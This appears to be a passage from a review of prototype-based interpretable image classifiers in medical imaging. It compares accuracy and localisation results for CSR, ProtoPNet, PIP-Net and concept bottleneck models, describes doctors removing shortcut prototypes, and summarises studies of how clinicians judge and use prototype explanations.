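| CBM, joint training | 88.6 | 50.1 | 45.5 |
| ProtoPNet | 94.1 | 41.4 | 38.5 |
| ProtoPool | 90.7 | – | 31.0 |
| ProtoTree | 94.0 | – | 66.1 |
| PIP-Net | 94.0 | 45.1 | 69.9 |
| CSR | 94.4 | 54.6 | 71.5 |

CSR did best on all three datasets, but its lead on TBX11K was only 0.3 points. ProtoPNet came that close only with 3,000 prototypes, and scored 89.3 with 600 or 1,500. CBMs scored only 24.5 on TBX11K with independent training and 60.5 with sequential training. The joint CBM scored much higher, which suggests leakage.

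A second team, Khanbayov, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), got very different results in *GRAPE* when they rebuilt CSR and tested it on TBX11K with three findings instead of 14. Its macro F1 averaged 70.6 over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 5.9. A CBM reached 97.8, and an ordinary network without concepts reached 99.3. The comparison favours these two models, because training adjusted all their layers for the diagnosis while CSR's image layers stayed fixed. Still, results vary so much between runs and set-ups that a lead of 0.3 points is little evidence of a real difference in accuracy.

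### Discarding 14 of 1,400 prototypes

Huy and colleagues asked a doctor to look through the tuberculosis model's prototypes and discard any that showed a shortcut instead of the finding. Removing 14 prototypes lowered macro F1 from 94.4 to 94.0, the same score as ProtoTree and PIP-Net.

The researchers then used the pointing game to check whether the explanations pointed to the lesions. For each X-ray with tuberculosis, the software finds the highest point of the heat map behind the diagnosis and counts a hit if that point lies inside the box marking the lesion. For CSR, ProtoPNet and PIP-Net, the heat map was the similarity map of the prototype that contributed most to the tuberculosis score. The CBM's heat map came from its most influential concept, and ProtoTree's came from the first level of its tree.

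| Model | Hits |
|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 7.8% |
| ProtoPNet | 8.8% |
| PIP-Net | 19.5% |
| CBM | 55.1% |
| CSR | 60.9% |
| CSR after the doctor's edit | 79.5% |

Three of these models had an F1 score of about 94 but pointed outside the lesion at least 80% of the time, which a user could not have known from F1 alone.

Removing 1% of the prototypes could change so many explanations because the test uses only the prototype that contributed most to each X-ray's diagnosis. If a few of the discarded prototypes often ranked first, removing them would put a different prototype first for many patients. The gain may therefore overstate how much the diagnoses changed, because the classifier still adds up the scores of 1,386 prototypes, some of which may respond weakly to the same shortcuts.

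Huy and colleagues suggest, based on the results, that the original model got some of its accuracy from shortcuts. That would explain the small fall in F1, because a shortcut still helps on test X-rays from the same source as the training images, just as the sea in a photograph helps a model identify an albatross.

F1 would also fall if the doctor had discarded a useful prototype by mistake. X-rays from another hospital could help distinguish these explanations, but Huy and colleagues tested the edited model only on TBX11K. The fall is also very small. If they used the same 1,800 test images as Khanbayov and colleagues, 200 of which show active tuberculosis, each additional missed case would lower macro F1 by about 0.1 points, so as few as four patients could account for the whole difference.

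### Location and meaning

Like other localisation scores, the pointing test shows where a prototype matched best, not what it responded to. The boxes in TBX11K mark tuberculosis, not each of the 14 findings. A peak inside a box therefore counts as a hit even if the top prototype is called "lung fluid" and the lesion contains no fluid, or if the prototype matched a rib that crosses the lesion.

Hit rates also vary greatly with the set-up. Khanbayov and colleagues measured 7.7% for CSR, 5.5% for the CBM and 5.3% for PIP-Net. They attribute the low rates to their coarse 7-by-7 similarity maps. They did not repeat the doctor's edit, so no one has yet confirmed the rise from 60.9% to 79.5%.

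### Correcting one X-ray at a time

A doctor can also correct CSR's diagnosis for a single patient. In an example from Huy and colleagues, the model diagnoses pulmonary oedema because it matched "lung fluid" and "enlarged heart". The doctor rejects "enlarged heart", then draws one box around the supposed fluid to make the model ignore it and another around an opacity to give it more weight. The diagnosis changes to tuberculosis.

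A doctor can reject a finding, which sets the scores of all its prototypes to zero, but can't add a finding that the model has missed. Boxes multiply every similarity map by 1 inside a positive box, 0 inside a negative box and, in the experiments, 0.2 everywhere else. Suppose a prototype's best match is 0.8 outside a positive box and 0.5 inside it. The outside match drops to 0.16, so the prototype's score becomes 0.5. Because the same weights apply to every map, a box around one lesion also weakens the evidence for other findings elsewhere in the X-ray.

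A medical student and a non-expert tried these corrections on TBX11K, starting from the model with all 1,400 prototypes:

| Correction | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 94.4 |
| Boxes drawn by the non-expert | 94.5 |
| Boxes drawn by the medical student | 94.7 |
| Boxes taken from the dataset's annotations | 94.9 |
| Findings rejected by the medical student | 95.1 |
| Both boxes and rejections by the medical student | 94.9 |

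Rejecting findings helped most, and adding boxes to the rejections slightly lowered the score. This may be because, as Huy and colleagues point out, if the model has matched the area in the box with the wrong finding, the box gives that match more weight. But the differences may amount to only a few patients, and with one medical student and one dataset, the ranking of these corrections could easily change.

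The participants also corrected only uncertain cases, in which the probabilities of the two most likely diagnoses were less than 0.3 apart. They did not correct confident mistakes, although a strong shortcut could cause them.

Khanbayov and colleagues developed a check for misplaced boxes. The doctor names the finding in the box, and the software warns if a different finding has a clearly higher average similarity there. In a simulation on TBX11K that gave some boxes the wrong label, the check caught 85.1% of the wrong boxes and wrongly flagged 16.4% of the correct ones. If doctors mislabelled 5% of their boxes, about four in five warnings would be false. A stricter setting wrongly flagged only 3.4% of the correct boxes but caught only 44.5% of the wrong ones. No clinicians took part, and when the doctor and the model disagree, the check doesn't show which is wrong.

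### Disabling prototypes in PIP-Net

Unlike the CSR study, *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues, 2023) tested a network on images in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. In its skin cancer dataset, coloured calibration patches appear in half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. A program compared the prototypes' matches with outlines of the patches and identified 43 prototypes that responded to them. The researchers set these prototypes' weights to zero without retraining the network. The test used malignant images with patches pasted in.

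| Test images | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| All ordinary test images | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| Benign images | 97.7% | 96.7% |
| Malignant images | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant images with pasted patches | 9.1% | 65.7% |

The edit made the model look slightly worse on the ordinary test images. The percentages work out to about eight more cancers found among the 361 malignant images and about 27 more false alarms among the 2,736 benign ones. The main benefit appeared when coloured patches were pasted onto images of cancers. Before the edit, a patch was enough to make the model call most of them benign, but afterwards it made little difference.

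Although the average number of relevant prototypes found in a benign image with patches fell from 13.6 to 2.6, the model could still recognise almost all of these images because it had learned other evidence for them.

The same researchers found a different kind of shortcut in a model for hip fractures. Twenty of its 42 prototypes for "fracture" responded only to a particular X-ray view, which the hospital takes in the emergency room when a patient can't move. Such patients often have a broken hip, so the view helps predict a fracture. But the doctor already knows that the patient can't move, and wants to learn from the model what the bone looks like.

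After the researchers disabled these prototypes, the model scored both classes zero for about half of the images with that view, which PIP-Net treats as declining to answer. The edit therefore showed that the model had no other evidence for many of these patients, but it didn't teach the model to find fractures. Nauta and colleagues don't report the edited hip model's overall accuracy.

A later project at the same hospital built an interface for doctors to reject or correct explanations of hip fractures. *Developing Interactive Systems for Enhanced Communication and Feedback Between Medical Experts* (Geerdink, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that most users were satisfied with the interface. But all users preferred YOLO, a model without prototypes, to PIP-Net, for both its classifications and its explanations. The conference abstract doesn't give the number of users or any accuracy after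 their corrections. It mentions that people drew boxes of very different sizes, some too imprecise for further training.

### How clinicians judge the prototypes

Few medical studies check whether prototypes explain a model's decisions. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 101 studies of medical images in detail. Only 26 of the models explained their results with image parts or example cases, and only four studies tested whether the explanations reflected how the model reached its results.

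Radiologists have found many prototypes unconvincing. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a radiologist accepted about 88% of a ProtoPNet's malignant prototypes but only 50% of the benign ones. In *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning*, which used three-dimensional mammograms, two radiologists instead accepted more of the benign prototypes. One accepted three of five benign prototypes and two of five malignant ones, while the other accepted four benign and no malignant ones. Of 22 classifications shown with explanations, one of them trusted 13 and the other only 7. These studies had too few prototypes and raters to establish which class is harder to represent, but they do show that experts can disagree about what to discard.

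Prototypes also overlap poorly with boxes drawn by physicians. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Prototype Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) reports that the area of overlap divided by the combined area averaged 0.25 for mammograms and images of bowel polyps, the same score as two equal-sized boxes that share 40% of their area.

Doctors may sometimes have no usable model to correct. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) reports that PIP-Net made meaningful predictions for only 2 of 14 chest X-ray labels. For the other 12, it scored zero on every measure, including specificity, the share of healthy cases the model gets right. A model that always answered "no" would have perfect specificity, so the zeros may reflect a failed run or a fault in the evaluation more than a limit of prototypes.

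Doctors may also believe a wrong explanation instead of correcting it. Proto-Caps, a network for lung nodules, has prototypes for named attributes such as a nodule's margin. Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2025), in *Proto-Caps*, describe a study in which six radiologists made diagnoses with the model's help. Explanations improved their accuracy when the model was right but tended to increase their errors when it was wrong. Gallée and colleagues suggest using the model mainly during development and testing, or as a warning when a radiologist may have missed a cancer.

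Prototypes did not reliably help with ultrasound images either. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate the age of fetuses from these images. Their average error was 23.5 days without help, 15.7 days with the model's prediction, and 14.3 days with both the prediction and prototypes. The improvement from adding prototypes was not statistically significant, and the model alone had an average error of only 9.4 days. Participants became slightly more confident with prototypes, but some made larger errors than with the prediction alone. Neither the participants' age nor their clinical experience predicted who would benefit.
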